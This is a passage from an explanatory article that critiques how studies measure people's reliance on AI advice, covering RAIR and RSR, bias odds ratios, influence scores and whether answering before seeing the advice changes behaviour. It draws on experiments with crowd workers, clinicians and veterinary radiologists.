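The increase in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR could easily be chance (p = 0.54). Seeing the advice lowered people's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points without explanations and raised it by 2.5 points with them. The difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.02).

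Schemmer and colleagues interpret the RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves instead, and the RAIR of 30% as a sign of severe underreliance. They argue that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because RSR would have fallen significantly if that were their only effect.

### Telling good advice from bad

The first of these readings doesn't hold up, and a little algebra shows why.

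In a task with two options, RAIR is the switch rate when the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, everyone who doesn't keep their correct answer must have switched, so the switch rate is 1 − RSR. The difference between the two switch rates is therefore:

RAIR − (1 − RSR) = RAIR + RSR − 1

If RAIR + RSR − 1 is zero, people switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, so their switching doesn't show that they can tell good advice from bad. The result is zero for someone who always follows the AI (RAIR 1, RSR 0), never follows it (RAIR 0, RSR 1), or switches at random 30% of the time (RAIR 0.30, RSR 0.70).

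The people who saw advice without explanations scored almost the same as the die roller. Their scores add up to 101.5%, so they switched only 1.5 percentage points more often when the AI was right (about 30% of disagreements) than when it was wrong (about 28%). Their RSR was high because they usually kept their own answer, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Most participants probably knew very little about which reviews were fake, since their first answers were right only 55.5% of the time and guessing would have given 50%. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) suggest that wrong advice may be easier to recognise than correct advice, because a person who disagrees with wrong advice has already solved the case, while a person who disagrees with correct advice has already failed to. This is plausible and could explain why RSR was higher than RAIR. But if people had been using such knowledge, they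 would have switched noticeably less often when they were right than when they were wrong, and without explanations they switched almost as often.

The equal switch rates also explain why the advice made this group slightly less accurate. Their first answers were right more often than the advice was, so when the two disagreed, the person was right more often than the AI. If people switch at about the same rate whether they or the AI are right, they lose more correct answers than they gain.

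People who saw explanations switched in about 39% of disagreements when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong, a difference of 8.3 points. Compared with people who saw no explanations, their switch rate was about 9 points higher for correct advice but only 2 points higher for wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have better support for their claim about explanations than for their claim about the 72%, and the change in accuracy is also consistent with the claim about explanations. The evidence is still weak because they don't test the difference between switch rates, each underlying score has a standard error of about 3 points, and each person contributed only a few usable disagreements.

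(One sentence in the 2022 paper has the two RSR values the other way round. The differences would then be about 0 and 11 points, so the conclusion would be much the same.)

The same calculation gives 0.20 for the first person in the running example and 0.36 for the stubborn person. The stubborn person is better at telling good advice from bad but follows too little of the good advice to benefit from it, so they finish with the same 69 correct answers.

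This is also why the 2022 paper's way of sorting people is misleading. The paper takes 0.5 as the score for random guessing on both scales and calls reliance appropriate when RAIR and RSR are both higher than that. The first person passes with 0.60 and 0.60, while the stubborn person fails with 0.36 and 1.00. But a guesser scores 0.5 on both scales only by switching half the time. A guesser who switches less often gets a lower RAIR and a higher RSR, so the line that separates guessing from judgement is the one where the two scores add up to 1.

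### Moving one score at the expense of the other

Anything that makes people warier of the AI in general will raise RSR and lower RAIR. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, one group saw GPT-4o's advice with the words it was less certain about highlighted in red or pink. Their RSR was 0.62, significantly higher than the 0.44 for people who saw the plain advice (p = 0.01), but their RAIR was 0.52 instead of 0.66. The fall in RAIR wasn't statistically significant, but it offsets most of the gain in RSR. The difference between the two switch rates (RAIR and 1 − RSR) only went from 0.10 to 0.14, so the highlighting seems to have made people more reluctant to switch without making them much better at choosing when to.

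A plain disclaimer reminding people to verify the information did better. RAIR was 0.71 and RSR was 0.56, so people switched at a rate of 0.71 when the AI was right and 0.44 when it was wrong, a difference of 0.27. The paper compares the two switch rates as a ratio, RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR), which equals 1 when people switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. By that measure, only the disclaimer was significantly better than plain advice (1.62 against 1.17, p = 0.04). The result comes from just two LSAT questions, and the disclaimer had no such benefit in the experiment's other task. The ratio also can't be calculated for someone like the stubborn person, who never follows wrong advice, because the denominator would be zero.

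In the other task, people estimated how many beans were in a jar. Someone who guesses 400 and sees advice of 800 may settle on 500, so the researchers had to decide how far a person must move before it counts as relying on the AI. They tried three cut-offs. For people who saw the plain advice, the scores were:

| Counts as relying on the AI | RAIR | RSR | RAIR + RSR − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving more than 1% of the way to the advice | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
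| Moving more than 50% of the way | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Moving more than 99% of the way | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.15 |

These are the same people making the same estimates. Their RSR rises from 0.15 to 0.68, and their RAIR falls, only because the researchers count fewer of their changes as reliance. Depending on which RSR value they saw, readers might think these people were good or bad at resisting bad advice.

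### Beating both the person and the AI

RAIR and RSR measure degrees of good and bad reliance, but they don't define how much is enough. In their 2023 paper, Schemmer and colleagues dropped the 0.5 threshold and proposed a separate criterion, under which a person relies appropriately on an AI if they are more accurate with its advice than either the person or the AI is alone. Researchers call this complementary team performance. The criterion is attractive because if a person and an AI together can't beat the better of the two, it would be simpler to let that one decide.

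This differs from judging appropriate reliance case by case. Someone could follow wrong advice several times and still meet the criterion, as long as they made up for those mistakes in other cases.

We can work out who meets it from RAIR, RSR and the number of disagreements. Let *a* be the number of disagreements in which the AI is right and *h* the number in which the person is right. In a task with two options, and as long as people keep the answers that the AI confirms:

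correct answers gained over the person alone = RAIR × *a* − (1 − RSR) × *h*

correct answers gained over the AI alone = RSR × *h* − (1 − RAIR) × *a*

For the first person, *a* is 25 and *h* is 15. They get 15 − 6 = 9 more correct answers than they would working alone, but 10 − 9 = 1 fewer than the AI. So they don't meet the criterion, and neither does the stubborn person, who also gets one fewer than the AI. The first person would have needed two more correct switches.

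Both quantities have to be positive. Schemmer and colleagues state only the second condition when they express the criterion in terms of RAIR and RSR, which is enough if the AI is at least as accurate as the person. In their experiment, the AI was less accurate. People who saw advice without explanations were right 53.9% of the time, above the AI's 50% but below the 55.5% they achieved on their own.

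People who saw explanations scored 56.3% on their final answers, above both the 53.9% for their first answers and the AI's 50%. But their improvement over their first answers wasn't statistically significant, so Schemmer and colleagues conclude that neither group reached complementary team performance and that their participants did not display appropriate reliance.

When the criterion isn't met, Schemmer and colleagues suggest relying on either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate. In the experiment that was the person, which would mean dropping the AI. But the AI was right only 50% of the time because the researchers chose so many reviews that it got wrong. On ordinary hotel reviews it was right 86% of the time, and people who could barely tell a fake review from a genuine one would have done much better by copying it.

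## How else can the sequence of first answer, advice and final answer be scored?

RAIR and RSR use only four of the eight possible sequences. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) used all eight in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* to measure what they call technological dominance, the influence that an AI system can exert on human judgement and decisions.

The phrase resembles the name of a 1998 theory, the theory of technology dominance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites it for the idea that people with little experience of a task are more likely to rely too much on automation. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) also addresses how individuals lose their skills and whole professions stagnate. The scores in this section cover a much shorter period, from a person's first answer on a case to their final one.

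### Eight names

Each sequence has a two-part name. "Beneficial" means that the final answer is right and "detrimental" that it is wrong. The second part describes what the person did with the advice:

- Over-reliance: they switched to the AI's answer.
- Self-reliance: they kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.
- Reliance: they kept an answer that the AI confirmed.
- Under-reliance: they dropped an answer that the AI confirmed.

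Casolin and colleagues set these names beside the ones other researchers use. The counts below are for the first person in the running example.

| First answer, advice, final answer | Cases | Technology dominance | Schemmer and colleagues | Traditional view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 45 | Beneficial reliance | No name | Appropriate reliance |
| Right, right, wrong | 0 | Detrimental under-reliance | No name | Underreliance |
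| Right, wrong, right | 9 | Beneficial self-reliance | Correct self-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 6 | Detrimental over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong, right, right | 15 | Beneficial over-reliance | Correct AI reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 10 | Detrimental self-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0 | Beneficial under-reliance | No name | Appropriate reliance |
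| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 15 | Detrimental reliance | No name | Overreliance |

The term "overreliance" can confuse anyone who reads more than one of these papers. Nearly everywhere else it means a mistake, but here it just means switching to the AI's answer. "Beneficial over-reliance" is therefore what Schemmer and colleagues call correct AI reliance, and it is the best possible result of advice.

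### Two odds ratios

Cabitza and colleagues' two main scores each compare a bad outcome with the good outcome that could have happened instead. *Automation bias* compares how often people give up a correct answer for wrong advice with how often they keep it. *Conservatism bias* compares how often people cling to a wrong answer against correct advice with how often they give it up. (Casolin and colleagues call the second score detrimental algorithmic aversion, and the 2026 extension calls it self-anchoring bias.)

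Both scores are ratios of odds. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it doesn't. Writing *N* for the number of cases:

automation bias = [given up ÷ (*N* − given up)] ÷ [kept ÷ (*N* − kept)], counting correct first answers that met wrong advice

conservatism bias = [kept ÷ (*N* − kept)] ÷ [given up ÷ (*N* − given up)], counting wrong first answers that met correct advice

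Casolin and colleagues give *N* in the first formula as the total number of cases with AI advice, which is 100. The first person's automation bias is therefore (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (9 ÷ 91) = 0.65, and their conservatism bias is (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (15 ÷ 85) = 0.63. If *N* were instead 15, the number of cases in which the first person was right and the AI wrong, the automation bias would be 0.44.

| Score | First person | Stubborn person | Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements |
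|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.65 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.63 | 1.93 | 2.62 |

A score above 1 means the bad outcome is more common than the good one. By this standard, the first person has neither bias, and the stubborn person has only conservatism bias.

These scores contain almost the same information as RAIR and RSR. When the relevant cases are a small part of the total, automation bias is close to (1 − RSR) ÷ RSR, which is 0.67 for the first person, and conservatism bias is close to (1 − RAIR) ÷ RAIR. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), who extend the 2023 framework in *Under what influence*, prefer the odds ratios because they find them more natural to interpret and argue that using the whole sample can make the estimates less uncertain.

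The second reason is doubtful. Suppose the first person judged another 1,000 reviews and agreed with the AI on every one. Their automation bias would go from 0.65 to 0.66, although we would still have only 15 cases from which to judge how well they resist wrong advice.

The scale is easy to misread. In Campagner and colleagues' formula, automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 0.5, and it has no finite value when RSR is 0 because the formula divides by zero. They nevertheless write that it equals 1 if and only if RSR is 0.

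Treating 1 as the dividing line also has the same problem as the 0.5 threshold for RAIR and RSR. The random switcher in the table appears to have a strong conservatism bias and no automation bias, but they are only deciding at random, with a low chance of switching. The product of the two scores is a rough check, since it is about 1 for someone who switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong (1.05 for the random switcher) and lower for someone who switches more often when it is right (0.41 for the first person).

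Researchers who only want to know about automation bias have a simpler option. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a 2012 proposal by Goddard and colleagues to measure how often people abandon a correct first judgement to follow wrong advice. The first person did this in 6 of 100 decisions.

### How far the advice moves people

Campagner and colleagues think researchers should go beyond reliance and measure influence, which they define as the power of the AI's output to change someone's mind or their confidence in a decision. Three of the 14 scores in their framework use information that RAIR and RSR leave out.

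The *influence index* measures how much closer people's answers move to the AI's after they see the advice. It is the agreement between the final answer and the advice, minus the agreement between the first answer and the advice, with both corrected for chance. The correction is needed because a person and an AI who both label reviews at random, half as fake and half as genuine, will still agree on about 50% of them. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha make this correction, so that 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.

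The first person agrees with the AI in 60 cases before seeing the advice and in 81 afterwards. If the two labels are equally common, the corrected values are 0.20 and 0.62, and the influence index is 0.42. The stubborn person's agreement rises from 60 cases to 69, which gives an index of 0.18. With equally common labels, the index is twice the rise in the agreement rate.

The index does not depend on whether the advice was correct. Someone who switched in all 15 disagreements where the AI was wrong, and in only 6 where it was right, would have the same index of 0.42 as the first person but end up with 51 correct answers instead of 69. The index is also low for anyone who mostly agreed with the AI at first. A person whose first answers matched the advice in 90 of 100 cases could not score above 0.20, even by switching in every disagreement.

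### When the AI confirms an answer

The most useful idea in Campagner and colleagues' extension is to keep confirmation cases, which RAIR and RSR leave out, and look at how the person's confidence changes in them.

Their *appropriate reliance* score is the share of all cases in which one of these things happens:

- The person gives up a wrong answer for correct advice.
- The person keeps a correct answer against wrong advice.
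- The person drops a wrong answer that the AI confirmed and ends up right.
- The AI confirms a correct answer and the person becomes more confident.
- The AI confirms a wrong answer and the person becomes less confident.

The first person earns 15 + 9 = 24 points from disagreements. If their confidence rises in 27 of the 45 cases where the AI confirms a correct answer, and falls in 3 of the 15 where it confirms a mistake, their score is (24 + 27 + 3) ÷ 100 = 0.54. The stubborn person also earns 24 points from disagreements, so the two people's scores differ only if their confidence changes differently.

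This is very different from "appropriate reliance" in papers that use the term to mean accuracy. The first person could score anything from 0.24 to 0.84 with the same 100 answers, depending only on their confidence ratings.

The scoring also sets an unreasonable standard. When the AI agrees with the first person, that person is right in 45 cases out of 60, or 75% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Agreement is therefore a good reason to become more confident, and someone who can't tell which confirmed answers are wrong should become more confident in all of them. But they get no credit for doing so in the 15 cases where both they and the AI are wrong. Someone who starts out certain and correct also gets no credit when the AI agrees, because the scale leaves no room for them to become more confident.

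### Correcting for luck

People can do well on the appropriate reliance score by luck, so Campagner and colleagues adjust it in the same way as agreement. They call the result *appropriate influence*:

appropriate influence = (appropriate reliance − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

The chance-corrected score is 1 when the original score is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is below chance. If the chance level were 0.50, the first person's 0.54 would become 0.08.

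The result depends on how chance is defined. Campagner and colleagues assume that the person's decisions are independent of the AI's and that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall. The second assumption is unrealistic because people often give the same rating twice on a scale with four or six points. If the first person's confidence never changed, their appropriate reliance would be 0.24 and their appropriate influence −0.52. They would seem to do much worse than chance, even though the advice had raised their accuracy from 60% to 69%.

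### Four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their scores to data from four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. In the largest, specialists and trainees looked for bleeding and inflammation in short endoscopy videos. In the others, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays, medical professionals classified heart traces (ECGs), and radiologists looked for knee injuries in MRI scans.

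The paper reports a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but its descriptions of the individual studies add up to 314 clinicians and about 13,900 decisions. About 12,000 of those decisions come from the endoscopy study and only 84 from the X-ray study.

| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Cases per clinician | Up to 90 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
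| Accuracy of the AI | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Final answer matches the advice | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Clinician changes to the AI's answer | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring (conservatism) bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |

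The most secure finding is in the fourth and fifth rows. Clinicians' final answers agreed with the AI in 71% to 81% of cases, but they changed to its answer in only 3% to 19%. In most of the cases where they agreed, they had already given the AI's answer before seeing its advice, as had the people in the running example.

The X-ray study has the highest influence index, 0.27, which Campagner and colleagues take as a sign that the orthopaedists benefited most from the AI. The orthopaedists did become more accurate, but the index can't show that. The paper also splits the seven orthopaedists by confidence and reports an index of 0.46 for the less confident group and 0.16 for the more confident group. Yet the advice nearly tripled the more confident group's odds of a correct diagnosis (an odds ratio of 2.86), while the less confident group's odds fell slightly (0.92), partly because those doctors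 sometimes abandoned correct diagnoses that the AI had just confirmed. The groups are tiny, but they illustrate that advice can influence one group more than another without helping it more.

The self-anchoring score of 6.94 for MRI means that when a radiologist was wrong and the AI was right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer six or seven times as often as they gave it up, which is a RAIR of about 0.13. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists too often overlooked correct advice, and suggest an information campaign about what the technology can do.

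Some of the other MRI figures are inconsistent. The overall influence index is 0.00, but it ranges from 0.03 to 0.18 across the paper's 12 overlapping subgroups of radiologists and types of advice. The overall automation bias, 0.02, is also lower than in every subgroup. An overall figure shouldn't be lower than the figure for every subgroup it combines. It is safer to say that the advice influenced the radiologists a little than that it had no effect.

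The paper also says that 19 scans read with the AI are enough to avoid one error, but its other figures suggest that the true number is nearer 100. Radiologists changed their answers in about 6% of cases. Changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by only 18 in every 100 changes, so the net gain was about one correct answer per 100 scans. The figure of 19 comes from a formula originally made for medical trials, which uses the average improvement relative to how much the radiologists differ from one another. A radiology department would probably read it as a count of scans.

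Appropriate influence is negative in three of the four studies, so the clinicians in them appear to have relied on the AI less appropriately than chance would predict. But in all four studies, they were more accurate after seeing the advice. The product of the two bias scores is also well below 1 every time, from 0.04 for X-rays to 0.40 for endoscopy, so clinicians switched more readily when the AI was right. In the endoscopy study, they followed it in roughly a third of disagreements when it was right and in fewer than a fifth when it was wrong. The negative scores probably owe a lot to clinicians whose confidence stayed the same. (The ECG study's description doesn't mention confidence ratings at all, and the paper doesn't explain how it scored the confirmation cases there.)

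Campagner and colleagues present the studies mainly as a demonstration and warn against generalising from them. They did not correct for testing many scores on many subgroups, and they advise other researchers to choose a few scores rather than use them all.

RAIR and RSR are better than the two odds ratios for most purposes, because a reader can tell at once that a RAIR of 0.60 means 15 corrections out of a possible 25. For confirmation cases, researchers can report separately how often confidence rose, fell or stayed the same when the AI confirmed a correct answer, and again when it confirmed a mistake. If these figures are combined with the disagreements in one score, readers can't tell which of them changed.

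This matters more if the combined score is used outside the laboratory. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) propose building the appropriate reliance score into medical AI development, clinician training and regulators' evaluations. The first person could raise their score from 0.24 to 0.69 without changing any answers, by reporting more confidence whenever the AI agreed with them.

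## Does answering first change how people use the advice?

Researchers can calculate RAIR, RSR and the switch rate only if people answer each case before seeing the advice. Answering first changes the task, and people may treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer. A radiologist who rarely follows correct advice in a two-stage experiment might follow it more often if it appeared alongside the scan.

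### What a recorded answer might do

Answering first may cause anchoring, in which an early judgement pulls later ones towards it. Someone who has just decided that a review is fake may then give the AI's advice too little weight. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (an odds ratio of 0.58), even after allowing for whether each answer was right. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people also tended to discount advice that was further from their first judgement, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it.

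These findings fit anchoring, but they don't show that recording an answer causes people to anchor on it. Someone with a strong opinion would resist advice even without recording an answer, and a large gap between their own estimate and the AI's is a reason to doubt the AI.

People may also want to appear consistent, to the researcher or to themselves. According to research cited in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), people find it hard to reverse a decision because they have already put effort into it and because admitting a mistake is uncomfortable. In one of the cited studies, Kirkebøen and colleagues found that people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even when the reversal had improved the result.

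Anchoring and consistency both make people switch less, whether the AI is right or wrong. Suppose committing to an answer made the first person in the running example a third less likely to switch. They would switch in 10 of the 25 disagreements where the AI is right, instead of 15, and in 4 of the 15 where it is wrong, instead of 6. Their RAIR would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and their RSR would rise from 0.60 to 0.73. They would finish with 66 correct answers instead of 69, even though their overreliance rate would fall from 70% to 63%.

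Answering first could also make people think harder, because they have to at least try the case themselves. If they saw the AI's answer from the start, they might never work through it. Thinking harder can lower the overreliance rate by giving people more correct first answers, even if RSR stays the same. RSR would probably rise too, since people would have better reasons for their answers.

The effect on RAIR is harder to predict. People who have thought about a case may recognise a correct answer more readily, or they may have become more convinced of their wrong answer. Extra thought will also correct the easiest mistakes before the advice arrives, so RAIR will cover only those that are harder to correct.

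The last possibility would have the opposite effect from anchoring. Asking someone the same question twice can suggest that the first answer was wrong, or that the researcher expects them to use the new information. People who interpret the second question this way will switch more often, whether or not the AI is correct.

| What answering first does | RAIR | RSR | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
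| Anchors people on their own answer | Down | Up | Down |
| Makes people want to appear consistent | Down | Up | Down |
| Makes people think harder | Up or down | Probably up | Down |
| Invites people to revise | Up | Down | Up |

We can check only the last column directly by comparing the two designs, because a one-stage design gives no RAIR or RSR. Three of the four effects lower the overreliance rate, so a lower rate among people who answer first doesn't show that they thought harder.

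People who see the advice immediately may also anchor on the AI's answer instead of their own, so neither design is a neutral baseline. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, present a mathematical model of how people use advice in each design. In their model, advice shown first can change which features of the case a person considers important. If the person answers first, the effect of the advice depends on whether it confirms or contradicts that answer.

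### Answering first as a way to make people think

The meal experiment in *To Trust or to Think* tested answering first as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways to interrupt quick, habitual decisions. One group chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then update their choice. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

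When the AI was wrong, people in the three forcing designs chose its ingredient 48% of the time instead of 64%, and the right one 27% of the time instead of 8%. People without any AI help chose the right one 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

These figures combine all three designs, so they don't show how much answering first achieved by itself. The paper found no significant differences among the three. If they were equally effective, that would count against anchoring and consistency as the main explanation, because people who waited 30 seconds had no recorded answer to defend. All three designs give people extra time to think. However, each design had only about 44 people on average, and each person saw only three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

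It is also unclear whether people in the forcing designs thought harder. They rated the system as more complex but the task as no more difficult.

People in the forcing designs avoided more of the AI's mistakes but apparently rejected more of its correct suggestions. Over all the questions, they identified the right ingredient 57% of the time and the others 56%. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these figures imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for the others. Li and colleagues also write that delayed advice may reduce overreliance but possibly increase underreliance.

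### Veterinary radiologists who hardly changed their minds

Fogliato and colleagues isolated the effect of answering first in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after making their own diagnoses, which they could then revise.

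The AI gave its confidence that each finding was present and displayed a red flag if its confidence was at least 60%. The reference answer was the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The researchers deliberately included many X-rays on which those radiologists disagreed.

| | Advice at once | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist reports a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
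| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |

Most of the agreement came from findings that both the AI and the radiologist considered absent, because only 7% of the possible findings were present and every answer was set to "no" until the radiologist changed it. This makes the first difference look tiny. The difference in the second row is more informative, though the evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.07 in a one-sided test, compared with 0.04 for the first).

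Better evidence comes from comparing findings just above and just below the 60% threshold, which should be similar apart from the flag. Radiologists who saw the advice immediately reported 48% of findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it. Those who answered first reported 40% and 25%. A statistical model estimated the jump at the threshold as 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the advice immediately and 11 for those who answered first, a significant difference (p < 0.01).

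Each finding is either present or absent, so we can calculate the usual overreliance and underreliance rates from the last two rows of the table. For the clearer findings, the overreliance rate was 38% when radiologists saw the advice immediately and 34% when they answered first. The underreliance rates were 4% and 6%, respectively. Anchoring on one's own answer would produce this pattern, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%, and below the AI's 94%.

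The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice. They switched in about 5% of disagreements with the AI, whereas people answering logic questions in He and colleagues' experiment switched in 45%. The radiologists had reported about 61% of the AI-flagged findings before they saw the flags, and they reported 65% afterwards. If the radiologists who saw the flags from the start were equally skilled, the flags raised the share they reported by about 10 percentage points instead of 4.

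Stubbornness may be only part of the explanation. In the hotel-review experiment, participants had to deal with one question at a time. The radiologists had to go back through a list of 33 findings they had just completed, and could leave everything as it was. Fogliato and colleagues compare this to the effort of returning to a task after an interruption, and found that the radiologists often spent little time looking at the AI's assessment. Experiments that record a first answer can therefore differ greatly in how much they press people to reconsider it.

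When radiologists reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those who had seen its advice from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. These estimates are very uncertain, partly because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But seeing the advice from the start may make people doubt answers they don't change, and no score based on answers would detect that doubt.

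Earlier comparisons with non-experts also had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found in 2019 that answering first improved predictions slightly, while Fogliato and other colleagues detected no difference in performance in a 2021 experiment.

### When answering first made clinicians less accurate

A more recent comparison is less favourable to answering first. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) examined five ways to divide diagnostic work between clinicians and an AI. It used four studies that seem to overlap heavily with the MRI, ECG, X-ray and endoscopy studies that Campagner and colleagues later scored for influence.

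In one of the five arrangements, which the researchers call displacement, the clinicians don't see the AI's answer. If the first clinician and the AI agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second clinician reads the case and effectively casts the deciding vote. The researchers simulated this by drawing a second clinician's first answer at random.

| Accuracy | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
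| Clinicians alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Advice at once | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Answer first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second clinician settles disagreements (simulated) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Cabitza and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is best everywhere. The simulated vote had the highest accuracy in three studies, although on X-rays its lead over answering first wasn't significant. It did badly on ECGs, where the second clinician was right only slightly more than half the time.

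Only the MRI and ECG studies compared the two real procedures directly. In both, people were more accurate when they saw the advice at once, by 7 percentage points in the MRI study and 16 in the ECG study. Following the AI more often can't explain either margin. If the MRI readers had switched more often without regard to who was right, their accuracy could have risen to the AI's 80% at most, but they reached 84%. Perhaps seeing the advice with the scan prompted them to look again at particular details. One radiologist in Fogliato and colleagues' study described checking whether they could see why the AI had read an image in a certain way.

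Both margins call for caution. In the MRI study, the same 14 radiologists used both procedures, but on different scans, and the paper doesn't report whether the two sets were equally difficult. In the ECG study, 44 medical professionals were randomly assigned to one procedure or the other, so each group had only about 20 people.

The ECG figure in particular looks too good to be the effect of timing alone. Among clinicians who answered first, the clinicians were initially right on 54% of traces, the AI was right on 70%, and the two agreed on 61%. The deciding-vote rule works only if there are two possible answers, and in that case these figures mean that at least one of them was right on about 82% of traces. To reach 82%, clinicians who saw the advice at once would have had to settle practically every disagreement correctly, unless they were better at reading ECGs in the first place, which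 is quite possible with groups this small.

Still, the MRI result suggests that the radiologists were less stubborn than they seemed. Campagner and colleagues suggested an information campaign because radiologists who had answered first so often overlooked correct advice. But if these are the same radiologists, as seems likely, they made much better use of the AI when they saw its advice immediately. Changing when the software shows its advice might work better than a campaign.

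The X-ray study shows that answering first doesn't always have this effect. Orthopaedists who answered first improved from 79% to 88%, well above the AI's 78%. The study had no group that saw the advice from the start, so we can't tell whether the orthopaedists would have done even better that way.

### Does this matter outside the laboratory?

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues acknowledge in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) that a two-stage design can isolate the effect of advice, but they study the one-stage design. They point out that in many real decisions nobody makes an independent judgement before the AI gets involved, and that people may anchor on their first guess. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers call the two-stage design "somewhat artificial" in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022). They argue that AI assistance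 is supposed to reduce people's workload, but this design makes people do the whole task before they get any help.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a RAIR or RSR from an experiment to predict reliance in a workplace where people see the advice immediately. A hospital might conclude from a RAIR of 0.13 that its radiologists will ignore the AI. But if its software shows the advice with the scan, the radiologists may rely on the AI too much.

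Comparisons within a two-stage experiment are safer. In the hotel-review experiment, people with and without explanations all had to answer first, so answering first can't by itself account for the difference between the two groups. But it could still hide or exaggerate the effect of an explanation. If highlighting words in a review mainly helps people decide where to look, it will probably help less once they have read the review and made up their minds.

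Employers can also have people answer before they see the AI's advice, and two-stage studies then test the procedure those employers use. Fogliato and colleagues tested both workflows because Mars was considering both for deployment. Li and colleagues list delayed advice as one of the three common types of AI assistance they found in conference papers from 2018 to 2021. Cabitza and colleagues did not measure the effects on dependence or skill, but they argue that clinicians who regularly make their own diagnosis first should become less dependent on the AI and less likely to lose their skills.

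Answering first may not take longer. The veterinary radiologists averaged 191 seconds per X-ray when they answered first and 189 seconds when they saw the advice from the start, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

Radiologists who answered first, however, found the AI useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% for those who saw the advice at once. They also rated its contribution to their speed lower, at 2.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.2 for the other group. If a workplace requires a first answer, busy staff may enter a careless one just to reach the advice. Answering first would then neither make them think more nor reliably show what they would have decided alone.

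Employers could limit the burden by using the procedure selectively. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where doing so is likely to improve the decision substantially. Fogliato and colleagues would rather show the advice from the start and ask radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with high-confidence AI advice about a critical finding.

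The simulated vote is another option, because it needs a second person's judgement only when the first person and the AI disagree. In the running example, answering first takes 200 answers for 100 reviews, while the vote would take 140. If the second person were right in 60% of the 40 disagreements, the vote would produce 45 + 24 = 69 correct answers, as many as the first person gets after seeing the advice. That 60% may be too high, since reviews on which a person and an AI disagree are probably harder than most.

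## Can the influence of advice be estimated without a first answer?

Many workplaces show the AI's advice from the start, so nobody records a first answer. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. They rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year.

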